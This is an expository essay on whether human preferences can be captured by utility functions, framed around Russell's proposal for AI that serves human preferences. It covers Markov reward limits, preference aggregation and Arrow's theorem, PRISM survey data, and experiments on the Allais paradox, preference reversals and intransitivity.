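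They proved that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, Bob moves about a grid and may choose any direction, but should always go in that direction. If always going left and always going up both earn the highest possible total, then left and up are both best moves on every square, so zigzagging between them earns just as much. Another example has the same structure as the dinners. Bob can take either of two actions in each of two states, and should take each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

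The zigzag argument holds generally. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a given set optimal if and only if the set can be defined by listing the allowed actions for each state. The set then contains every policy that takes only allowed actions, and no other policies. These lists can't require the choice on one square to match the choice on another. They also can't require randomness, so no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

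Abel and colleagues examined how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each condition. In nearly all conditions, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies, so these shares are a poor guide to how often rewards fail to express real tasks. They do suggest that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

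If Alice knows the environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. If she isn't sure where Bob will work, there may be no single reward that suits every possible environment, even when each has a suitable reward of its own. She could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some list of separate rewards can always characterise a given set of policies, provided that none of the policies involves chance.

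These limits all come from the form of the reward. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many trajectories always has a utility function, so the limits don't show that anyone's preferences lack one.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Complete futures can include anything a person might care about, but this breadth creates the opposite problem: any behaviour maximizes some utility function over them. For any creature, we can define a function that assigns 1 to the complete future that actually occurs and 0 to every other. The creature's behaviour then achieves the highest possible value. If chance affects what happens, the function can instead assign 1 to every future in which the creature always acts as it is disposed to act, so the creature is certain to get 1.

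The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against the claim that a sufficiently coherent machine must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows him in concluding that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals.

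The construction works equally well on people. When Harriet tries to win a game of chess and loses, one utility function assigns 1 to the history in which she loses, and by that function she got exactly what she wanted. Maurice, the traveller, prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. Someone could charge him a small fee for each swap until he was back where he started with less money. This would seem to show that his preferences are inconsistent, unless he enjoys going round. AI Impacts observes that an airline could likewise claim to have exploited its passengers, who pay to end up at home again, and that the passengers wouldn't be worried.

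If only the end state counted, the charge against Maurice would hold, because he could have been at home with more money. But by that standard, nobody could rationally pay for a holiday. Defining options narrowly makes the axioms easy to violate and misdescribes what people care about. If the options are complete histories, no single course of behaviour can violate the axioms.

Russell's definition avoids at least the simple form of this objection, because the ranking comes from the viewer's judgment of the films rather than from fitting a function to her behavior. The function that assigns 0 to everything that doesn't happen makes Harriet indifferent between a future in which she has tea instead of coffee and one in which her children die, if neither occurs. She would not be indifferent if she watched the two films, so the function misrepresents her preferences. The twitching creature would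 have no opinion of either film, so it has no preferences by this definition, even though some utility function fits all its twitches.

Her answers can also go round in a circle, as Maurice's choices do, and then no utility function fits them.

Maurice might still object that staying at home is cowardly if he turned down the mountains but not if he turned down Rome, so these are different futures and his preferences were never circular. A complete film would show what he turned down, so there are indeed two films of Maurice at home. The philosopher John Broome, who devised the example, would treat them as different options only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Russell's definition suggests the more modest test of asking Maurice which he prefers. If he prefers the one in which he wasn't a coward, his preferences aren't circular. They are circular if he is indifferent between the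 two and also doesn't care what he turned down for Rome or the mountains.

A machine can't hold these screenings, though. It has to work from what people do and say, and the trivial function fits that evidence as well as any other function unless the designers assume something more about what people are like.

### A billion futures

There are also too many complete futures for a person to rank one by one. Real futures differ in far more than 30 ways, but even 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether Harriet gets coffee, whether she ever learns Italian and whether a cyclist is hurt, would give 2³⁰ futures, or 1,073,741,824. Harriet would need 34 years to look at each one for a second. Ranking them all by comparing two at a time would take about 31 billion comparisons even with an efficient method, which is nearly a thousand years at one comparison a second.

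This rules out storing a preference ordering as a list, but a person can have an ordering without one. People can tell which of two ten-digit numbers is larger without having memorised the answer for every pair. Harriet's preferences might also follow from a compact rule. If each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount, 30 numbers would be enough to rank all billion futures. Allowing every pair of features to interact, as the two dinners do, would add 435 more. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that the simple sum works exactly when a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature, taken separately, the same chances. The diner with his two coins violates that condition, and most people probably violate it for some pair of lotteries.

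The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He wrote that the advice to look before you leap, taken to its extreme, would have a person choose now, in every detail, one policy for her whole life. He thought this ridiculous, since nobody could even plan a picnic that way. People instead reason about what he called small worlds, simplified situations that ignore most distinctions. The grand world leaves out nothing that matters to the person.

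In Savage's example, Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. These are definite results in the small world but lotteries in the grand world, because the convertible will be worth its drawbacks only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying any car if someone in his family falls ill.

The small world is good enough as long as "owning the convertible" stands for the same lottery over the rest of Jones's life however he comes to own it. Suppose the convertible is worth 10 to him if the holiday happens and 2 if it doesn't, and the sedan is worth 5 either way. If the holiday has an even chance, the convertible is worth 6 on average, so Jones can use that number, ignore the holiday and buy the convertible. But if buying the convertible would use up his holiday savings, it is worth only 2 and he should take the sedan.

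Similarly, if fetching coffee affects only three of the 30 features, and Harriet would rank the eight combinations of those three in the same order whatever the other 27 were, then the robot can ignore the other 27, which have more than 134 million possible combinations. Both conditions are often close to true for errands, so people can order coffee without first working out their preferences about everything else. The first condition fails if the robot can also steal the coffee, because "Harriet has coffee" then stands for different futures depending on how the robot got it. A robot with more ways of getting coffee therefore has to include more features in its small world than the person who asked for it does.

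Savage doubted that people would often be misled by a small world that only looked sound. But he admitted that he had no practical test for telling such a world from a sound one, and he considered that a reason for caution.

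## Whether all people share one utility function

Critics often ask whose values researchers will put into machines meant to serve human preferences. Gardels raised a version of this objection in an essay on the Tower of Babel, arguing that no single idea of the good life suits all peoples. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of human values. He proposes that machines learn to predict people's preferences using a separate model for each person, billions in all, and these models need not agree. Russell doesn't think this is too much for future systems, since Facebook already kept over two billion individual profiles when he wrote *Human Compatible*, though predicting which life someone would prefer is much harder than keeping a profile.

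Russell blames part of the confusion on the word "value". In ordinary speech, a person's values are what she relies on in a moral dilemma, such as whether to report a friend's crime. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, and a liking for anchovies counts as much as a principle. Russell means the technical sense, so he would rather say "preferences". He isn't trying to build machines that resolve moral dilemmas, and he thinks they could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. The models still include moral views, but as facts about particular people. If Ann thinks it wrong to eat animals, she prefers futures with fewer slaughterhouses, and a good model of Ann will predict that.

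Even people with identical tastes would need separate utility functions. Suppose Ann and Ben both love cake and there is one slice left. Ann prefers the future in which she eats it and Ben prefers the future in which he does, so they rank the same two complete futures in opposite orders. To share a utility function, they would have to agree on who gets the slice and on everything else either of them cares about, and hardly any two people can agree on all of that.

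### What people want from AI systems

People might still agree on most things that matter to a designer. Some of the best evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that researchers collected in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. One question asked them to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 answers. A researcher read each one and recorded which of about fifty values it mentioned, and whether the person wanted that value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. These are some of the counts:

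| What the AI would be or do | Wanted | Mixed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful, friendly or caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Be polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Seem human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Have guardrails on its content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influence users or take sides | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other request reached 25%. The low figures are weak evidence of disagreement, because the answers averaged 40 words and someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The rows in which people asked for opposite things are stronger evidence. Some wanted an AI that would feel like a real person to talk to, while others found the idea creepy.

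The many people who asked for truth also disagreed about what they wanted. Some wanted facts backed by expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems were suppressing. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

The coding was fairly subjective. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and their agreement with the first coder was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The first coder had also seen an AI model's coding before she finished her own. The sample included only one African country and two South American ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to world opinion. Still, a few real conflicts are enough to refute a shared ranking, and coding errors probably don't account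 for all of them.

PRISM participants also rated chatbot answers to their own prompts, so the data show both what they asked for and what they rewarded. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 of these rated answers. Longer answers got higher ratings on average, but participants differed in how much length mattered to them. On a common scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives longer answers lower ratings.

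However, knowing who was rating hardly helped to predict the ratings. Without personal information, a simple model put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better general model raised it by 1.11. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back two years later for a blind test. On a 100-point scale, a model adapted to each person's own earlier ratings scored only about 1.5 points higher than one trained on everybody's ratings. An ordinary model scored roughly six points below the adapted model and four points below the one trained on everybody's ratings.

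People may well be similar in what they like in a chatbot's answer, but we can't tell from the results how similar, because a typical participant had only six conversations. Chen and colleagues simulated people who differed by the estimated amounts, and so little data still gave very unreliable estimates for individuals. This is more of a problem for Russell's billions of models than for his view that people differ, since a machine may have good reason to keep a separate model of Ben but have little data for it.

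### One decision for many people

A chatbot can be chatty with one user and formal with another, but a machine that chooses the site of an airport has to choose one site for all the residents. If the residents disagree, modelling each person's preferences separately isn't enough to make the choice. The machine also needs a rule for combining those preferences, and the designer constructs any utility function that the rule produces for the whole town.

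Chatbot designers use such a rule when they train one reward function on many people's judgements. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) motivates the practice as an attempt to learn the sum of the users' utilities. But *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that a reward function that gives each feature of an answer a fixed weight can, even with the best possible training, rank one answer above another when every person chose the other.

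The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences, or those of whoever decides for it, satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function U is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

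U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

To make every weight positive, the group must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects.

Suppose, for example, that outcome X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and Z gives each of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the group must be too. The group also satisfies the axioms, so it values the toss at the average of its values for X and Y. If X is worth 2 to the group and Y is worth 3, Z must be worth 2.5, which is Ann's 0.5 weighted by 2 plus Ben's 0.5 weighted by 3. The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

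The second condition is open to objection. Suppose there is one kidney, Ann and Ben both need it, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. By the independence axiom, the group must be indifferent between tossing a coin for the kidney and giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that losing a fair toss and never having had a chance are different futures, and that Ben's utility function can assign them different values. This reply helps if Ben cares about the difference, but someone might think the toss is fairer even if he doesn't.

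*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to fight a duel, and each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and walking away at 0. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and prefers to fight. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4. A machine that gives them equal weight would stop the duel even though both want it, and it would probably be right to. People who disagree about the facts can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons, and it isn't obvious that a machine should respect that kind of agreement.

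Small departures from the third condition matter less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the group nearly respects unanimity, its utility function is nearly a weighted sum. The proof still assumes that every individual has a utility function.

### Ann, Ben and the size of a unit

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Giving everyone a weight of 1 sounds fair, until one asks what the numbers mean. Suppose Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A:

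| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ben, with his numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| New sum | 1 | 1.2 |

The first sum is higher for A and the second is higher for B. Ben's preferences haven't changed, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Doubling his numbers has the same effect on the sum as doubling his weight. So, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes, the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless something else gives the utility scales a meaning.

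An interpersonal comparison has to supply that meaning by establishing whether getting A instead of B matters more to Ann than getting B instead of A matters to Ben. Adding their utilities requires only a common unit, because adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers would raise the totals for A and B equally and leave their ranking unchanged. A rule that favours whoever is worst off also requires comparing how well off Ann and Ben are.

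We make such comparisons all the time. If Ann has a migraine and Ben has a slight headache, most of us would give Ann the last aspirin without worrying about the theory. It's much harder to find a method that works for everyone and every choice.

One method is to give everyone's scale the same length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) keeps each person's values between 0 and 1 and compares this to the principle of "one person, one vote". If we stretch Ann's and Ben's numbers to fill the range, they tie. But when the options are complete futures, 0 and 1 are each person's worst and best possible futures. If Ben has an overwhelming horror of one fate, that fate gets his 0, and all the ordinary futures get values close to 1. His wish for B then counts for almost nothing because he has a phobia, which seems unfair.

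The details of such methods can change the outcome of real cases. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights for the criteria that a policy should consider, rescales each list so that its squared weights add up to 1, and then averages the lists. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about survival, and another cares equally about survival and time spent waiting. Their lists are (1, 0) and about (0.71, 0.71), which average to about (0.85, 0.35). If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, the lists would be (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.75, 0.25).

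Now suppose one patient leads by 1 point on survival and another leads by 2.5 points on waiting. Under the first method, these leads are worth about 0.85 and 0.88, so the patient who has waited longer gets the heart. Under the second, they are worth 0.75 and about 0.63, so the other patient gets it, even though neither stakeholder's preferences have changed.

Economists have looked for an external unit for comparing people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable when some standard change to the world, such as one more unit of a particular good, adds the same amount to everybody's utility wherever they start. They don't claim that people with equal utilities are equally happy. Money is the obvious candidate for the unit. If Ann would pay £100 to get A and Ben would pay £60 to get B, A ranks higher when measured in money.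 But if Ann earns £50 an hour and Ben earns £10, Ann is offering two hours of work and Ben is offering six, so B ranks higher when measured in hours. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may qualify, that the resulting sums will generally rank the options differently, and that choosing between the units takes further economic or moral considerations.

### Arrow's theorem

Trying to avoid the problem by using only people's rankings, and ignoring how strongly they feel, can leave a group with no utility function. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora are choosing a dinner to share. Ann ranks pizza first, then curry, then noodles. Ben ranks curry first, then noodles, then pizza. Cora ranks noodles first, then pizza, then curry. If they vote on two dishes at a time, pizza beats curry, curry beats noodles and noodles beat pizza, each by two votes to one. Each person's preferences are transitive,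 but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like Maurice's, so no utility function represents the majority's preferences.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while also meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one can be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture about training language models, Lambert lists the theorem among the limits of utility theory that social choice researchers discovered early.

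Arrow excluded information about how strongly people feel and comparisons between people's feelings. Amartya Sen later showed that including everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities doesn't help by itself, because each person's scale can still be stretched separately, as Ben's was. A common unit does help, and Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses one and otherwise keeps to Arrow's conditions has to add up utilities. So Arrow's theorem makes interpersonal comparison hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that combining preferences is impossible.

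### Whether a sum respects everyone

Russell replied to Gardels that a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities automatically respects their differences. If an action affects only Chinese people, he wrote, the choice will reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and if it affects only Americans, it will reflect their supposed individualism. If it affects both, the decision-maker has to make trade-offs, whether it is a machine, the United Nations or God.

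Anyone who is indifferent between two actions adds the same amount to both totals, so they don't influence the choice. But people care about each other's lives. If millions of Americans disapprove of how families live in China, or the reverse, their disapproval also counts in the sum, and few actions will matter to people in only one country. A designer could leave out preferences about other people's lives, but that might also exclude a father's wish for his daughter to do well.

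Russell doesn't seem to want a plain sum. In the same exchange, he said that if someone believes on religious grounds that you should be killed, your right to life trumps that belief "every time". A plain sum can't guarantee this. If your death lowers your utility by 1,000 units and raises each believer's by one, 1,001 believers are enough to outweigh you. Russell concluded that there must be an upper limit on how much such beliefs count. That may well be true, but it is a moral judgement he has added to the sum. He also lists the preferences of evil people and interpersonal comparison among the open problems for his approach.

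Even if everyone's utility could be measured in a common unit, some people would object to maximising the sum. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, while another gives each of them 4. The first policy has the larger sum, but many people would choose the second. People also disagree about whether to maximise total or average utility when the machine's actions affect how many people will exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that a very powerful machine would produce vastly different worlds depending on the rule. Maximising the total could lead it to create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, whereas the number of people would make no difference to a machine maximising the average.

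Keeping billions of separate models answers the charge that Russell would impose his own values on everyone, but only for the models themselves. The charge still applies to choosing the rule that combines them, because people disagree about that choice on moral grounds and data about their preferences cannot settle it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating this as a political problem that calls for a fair and democratic way of deciding. The choice of rule matters much less when everyone prefers the same option, since any sum with positive weights will then rank that option highest.

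## Whether one person has one utility function

Adding up people's utilities makes sense only if each person has a utility function. Psychologists and economists have been testing this since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles for modest sums. Such choices are very different from choosing between two lives, but the axioms make exact predictions about gambles, so it is fairly easy to tell when someone's choices violate them.

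### Allais's hundred tickets

The choices between $2400 and $2500 are a small-stakes version of ones that Maurice Allais put to an audience of economists in Paris in 1952. Their answers didn't fit expected utility theory either, but they dismissed this as a mere irregularity. The best-known version has much bigger prizes:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
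| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, because a guaranteed million is hard to turn down. Most also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equally low and D's prize is five times as big.

As with the smaller prizes, no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 10/11, and the second requires it to be less.

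The table shows that independence is the axiom responsible. A and B pay the same as each other on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under independence, the first 89 tickets shouldn't affect either choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

The usual defence, that it would be awful to miss a sure win, offers a way out if the outcomes are complete futures. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is then a different outcome from winning nothing with D, and it can have a lower utility. Suppose that $1 million is worth 0.9 and that the regret lowers the value of nothing from 0 to −0.2. The expected utilities are then

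A: 0.9

B: 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899

C: 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099

D: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1

and one utility function fits both choices. This works only for people who really would mind the regret that much. A theorist who may add a new feeling for every awkward choice can make anybody look consistent.

A later experiment gives the regret explanation some support. Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2021) added a third choice, in which the first 89 tickets pay $8 million under both options. The other eleven all pay $1 million under one option, while under the other, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Neither option guarantees a fixed amount, so someone who chose A only because it was a sure thing has no reason to avoid risk in this choice. People who had made Allais's pair of choices still tended to avoid the option with the losing ticket. After accounting for this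 dislike of winning nothing, the researchers found no significant evidence that certainty itself attracted people.

The economists John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found that professional traders made the inconsistent pair of choices less often than students did. Perhaps some of the students would have changed their answers with practice, although people who become traders may have been more consistent to begin with.

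### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Regret is less helpful in explaining what the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets, each made up of a fairly safe bet with a good chance of a small prize and a long shot at a larger one. People first said which bet they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. People who had chosen the safe bet often put a higher price on the long shot. In the first of three experiments, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

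Suppose Harriet prefers a safe bet, with a 90% chance of $10, to a long shot, with a 30% chance of $30. She says the lowest price she would accept is $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot. If those prices are right, she is indifferent between the safe bet and $8, and between the long shot and $12. She prefers $12 to $8, so she should prefer the long shot, but she prefers the safe bet. No assignment of numbers to the two bets and the two sums of money can represent all these preferences.

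Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people arrive at their answers. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize affects it less. Eye-tracking evidence fits part of this account, since the task changes how much attention people give to the amounts and the probabilities.

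Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott say in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed possible explanations that would make the result harmless, such as participants not caring about imaginary money or behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

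Experimenters commonly encourage honest pricing by asking the participant to name a minimum selling price and then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offered amount, and otherwise she plays the bet. She can't gain by misstating what the bet is worth to her, because too high a price can only make her miss a good sale and too low a price can only make her sell for too little. In Grether and Plott's first experiment, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when nothing depended on their answers, and 70% of the time when real money was at stake.

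The effect isn't confined to students either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where customers also chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. This happened both with bets that would lose money on average and with favourable ones.

Still, the reversals cost far fewer dollars when experimenters used people's prices from the later rounds of a repeated auction instead of the opening rounds. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals partly to the form of the question and partly to chance variation in people's choices. Chance variation alone would produce mistakes in both directions, so it can't easily explain why far more people overprice the long shot than the safe bet.

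### Tversky's gambles and the adviser's walk

Allais's choices violate independence. Intransitive choices would be a more serious problem for utility functions, because without transitivity the options can't even be ranked. The psychologist Amos Tversky claimed to have found intransitive choices in 1969, and hundreds of later papers cite his study.

Tversky used five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose, from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40 (in 2007 dollars). The chances of neighbouring gambles are hard to tell apart, so a person might choose the bigger prize each time. But the difference in chances between the first and last gambles is obvious, so the same person might choose the likelier win there, and their preferences would then form a circle. Tversky showed people each of the ten pairs twenty times, mixed in with other gambles so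 that they wouldn't remember their answers. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and by this measure some people's preferences did form circles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show what is wrong with this measure. A student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center, the business library or the coffee shop. Over time, she chooses the alumni center over the library in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 out of 30. That looks like a circle, but she is simply picking whichever place is closer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Here are her rankings:

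- Monday: alumni center, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni center
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni center, library

Every ranking is transitive. The circle appears only when the student combines the rankings from different days, just as majority voting produced a circle from the dinner rankings of Ann, Ben and Cora.

Some patterns of choice can't come from such a mixture, however. Imagine another adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If his rankings are always transitive, there is at most a 10% chance that he ranks B above A and at most a 10% chance that he ranks C above B. He must therefore rank them A, B, C at least 80% of the time, and choose A over C at least that often. If he does so only 70% of the time, some of his preferences were intransitive, assuming that each choice reflects his preference at the time. In general,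 if P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, and so on, any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

The first adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. The second scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to the eight people in Tversky's main experiment. Six of them broke the condition somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain, and another was borderline. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, which makes the evidence for intransitivity weaker still.

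The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices covering three sets of gambles, including one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals, and played one of the chosen gambles for real. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of answers broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same student. The test wasn't especially lenient, since in simulations it caught about 77% of randomly generated patterns that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

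Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task. They find that a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fits most individuals very well, and that many show circles of the kind Tversky measured where the model predicts them. A mixture of transitive rankings can also produce those circles, but it doesn't predict where they will appear. However, *Risky Decision Making* reports that several recent attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for each choice with the rival assumption that they have true preferences and sometimes make errors in reporting them.

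The evidence for circular preferences is therefore thin, at least for simple gambles. But Regenwetter and colleagues preserve transitivity by letting a person's ranking change from one choice to the next. There are 120 ways to rank five gambles, and their model allows a student to move between all of them during the experiment. So a student who passes the test for transitivity may still have no single utility function. The researchers don't want to attribute all the variation to error, because some people choose each gamble in a pair about half the time, and it would be strange for someone with a clear preference to get it wrong that often. Some of those people may be indifferent or undecided, but the experiment gave them no way to say so.

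### What the experiments imply for the two films

These results have at least three possible interpretations. People may have one stable ordering but make mistakes in applying it. They may have several orderings and move between them. Or they may have no ordering of the options until someone asks, and then construct an answer by a method that depends on the question.

Each makes different predictions about someone who watches the two films of her future. Suppose she watches them again on another day, or says how much she would pay for each life instead of picking one, or gets as much time and help as she wants:

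| | Another day | Paying instead of picking | More time and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about a stable ordering | Same answer, apart from slips | Answers may conflict | Conflicts shrink |
| Several orderings | Answer may change | Answers agree if her state is the same | Answers still vary between days |
| Answers constructed when asked | Similar if the question is the same | Answers conflict in a predictable direction | Conflicts may remain |

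Russell needs something close to the first row. He blames inconsistent choices on the difficulty of deciding, and the films are supposed to remove that difficulty. The evidence from traders and repeated auctions supports him, since experience seems to make people more consistent. Some mistakes are also easy to recognise. If Harriet saw that her prices and her choice implied circular preferences, she might well say that $12 had been too much to ask for the long shot.

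Someone whose preferences seem to change may still have a single ordering, if what changes is part of the futures being compared. The adviser always prefers less walking, and a film of each future would show which building she had been teaching in, so her options differed on the three days. But suppose a woman picks the adventurous life after a good night's sleep and the quiet one after a bad night. She watched the same two films both times, and neither film includes how tired she was when she watched it. We could record that she picks adventure in 70% of viewings, but that measures how often she prefers it, not how much. We could also count only the choices she makes when well rested, but then someone has to decide that those are the right ones to count.

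If people construct their answers, the definition gives only one of several possible results, because it relies on the viewer's pick. An equally natural definition might use the number of years of her life she would give up to have one future instead of another, and she might then favour the more spectacular one. Russell could reply that picking matters more because people act by choosing, not by stating how much they would give up. That is a reasonable ground for a convention, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the films revealed a preference she already had. The volunteers in the cold-water experiment, who judged two trials by how they remembered them, could also have constructed their preference when asked.

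Probably all three things happen. Few people need to construct a preference for having two working legs, and nobody has shown that people reverse that preference when asked for a price. Researchers picked gambles of similar value for these experiments to get people to make inconsistent choices, so the results don't show that most preferences are this fragile. But lives differ in far more ways than bets do, so some pairs of lives may be at least as hard to compare.

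### Which Derek to serve

People's preferences obviously change over a lifetime. Russell points out that they practically have to, since newborns have none of the detailed, culturally informed preferences of adults. He suspects that children pick up some of these by watching the people around them and adopting preferences that would explain those people's behavior. He also finds it hard to say how changing one's preferences could be rational, because a person who changes them becomes less likely to do what she now wants.

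*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate it. Going by what Derek wants now, the assistant should encourage him to write, but once he was a poet he would wish it hadn't.

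This is a version of Russell's question about whether to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The films make it a little easier, because Derek would see his future misery and could take it into account. But he might think a few good poems are worth a miserable life. His younger self would then prefer poetry even knowing about the misery, and his older self would still disagree.

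The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020) Russell cites at this point, argues for an average. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and says that she should choose what maximises a weighted average of their utilities:

U = w₁u(past) + w₂u(present) + w₃u(future).

The weights needn't be equal. She might give more to selves who resemble her than to selves with whom she has little in common.

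Ignoring his past preferences, suppose Derek now values being a poet at 10 and staying in his office job at 0. If he becomes a poet, his later self will value that life at −10, and if he stays in the office, his later self will value that life at 0. If his present and later selves get equal weight, poetry scores (10 − 10)/2 = 0, which ties with the office's score of 0. Poetry scores 2 and wins if his present self gets a weight of 0.6, but scores −2 and loses if that weight is 0.4. Averaging makes the question precise, but in a case like this the answer depends on the weights.

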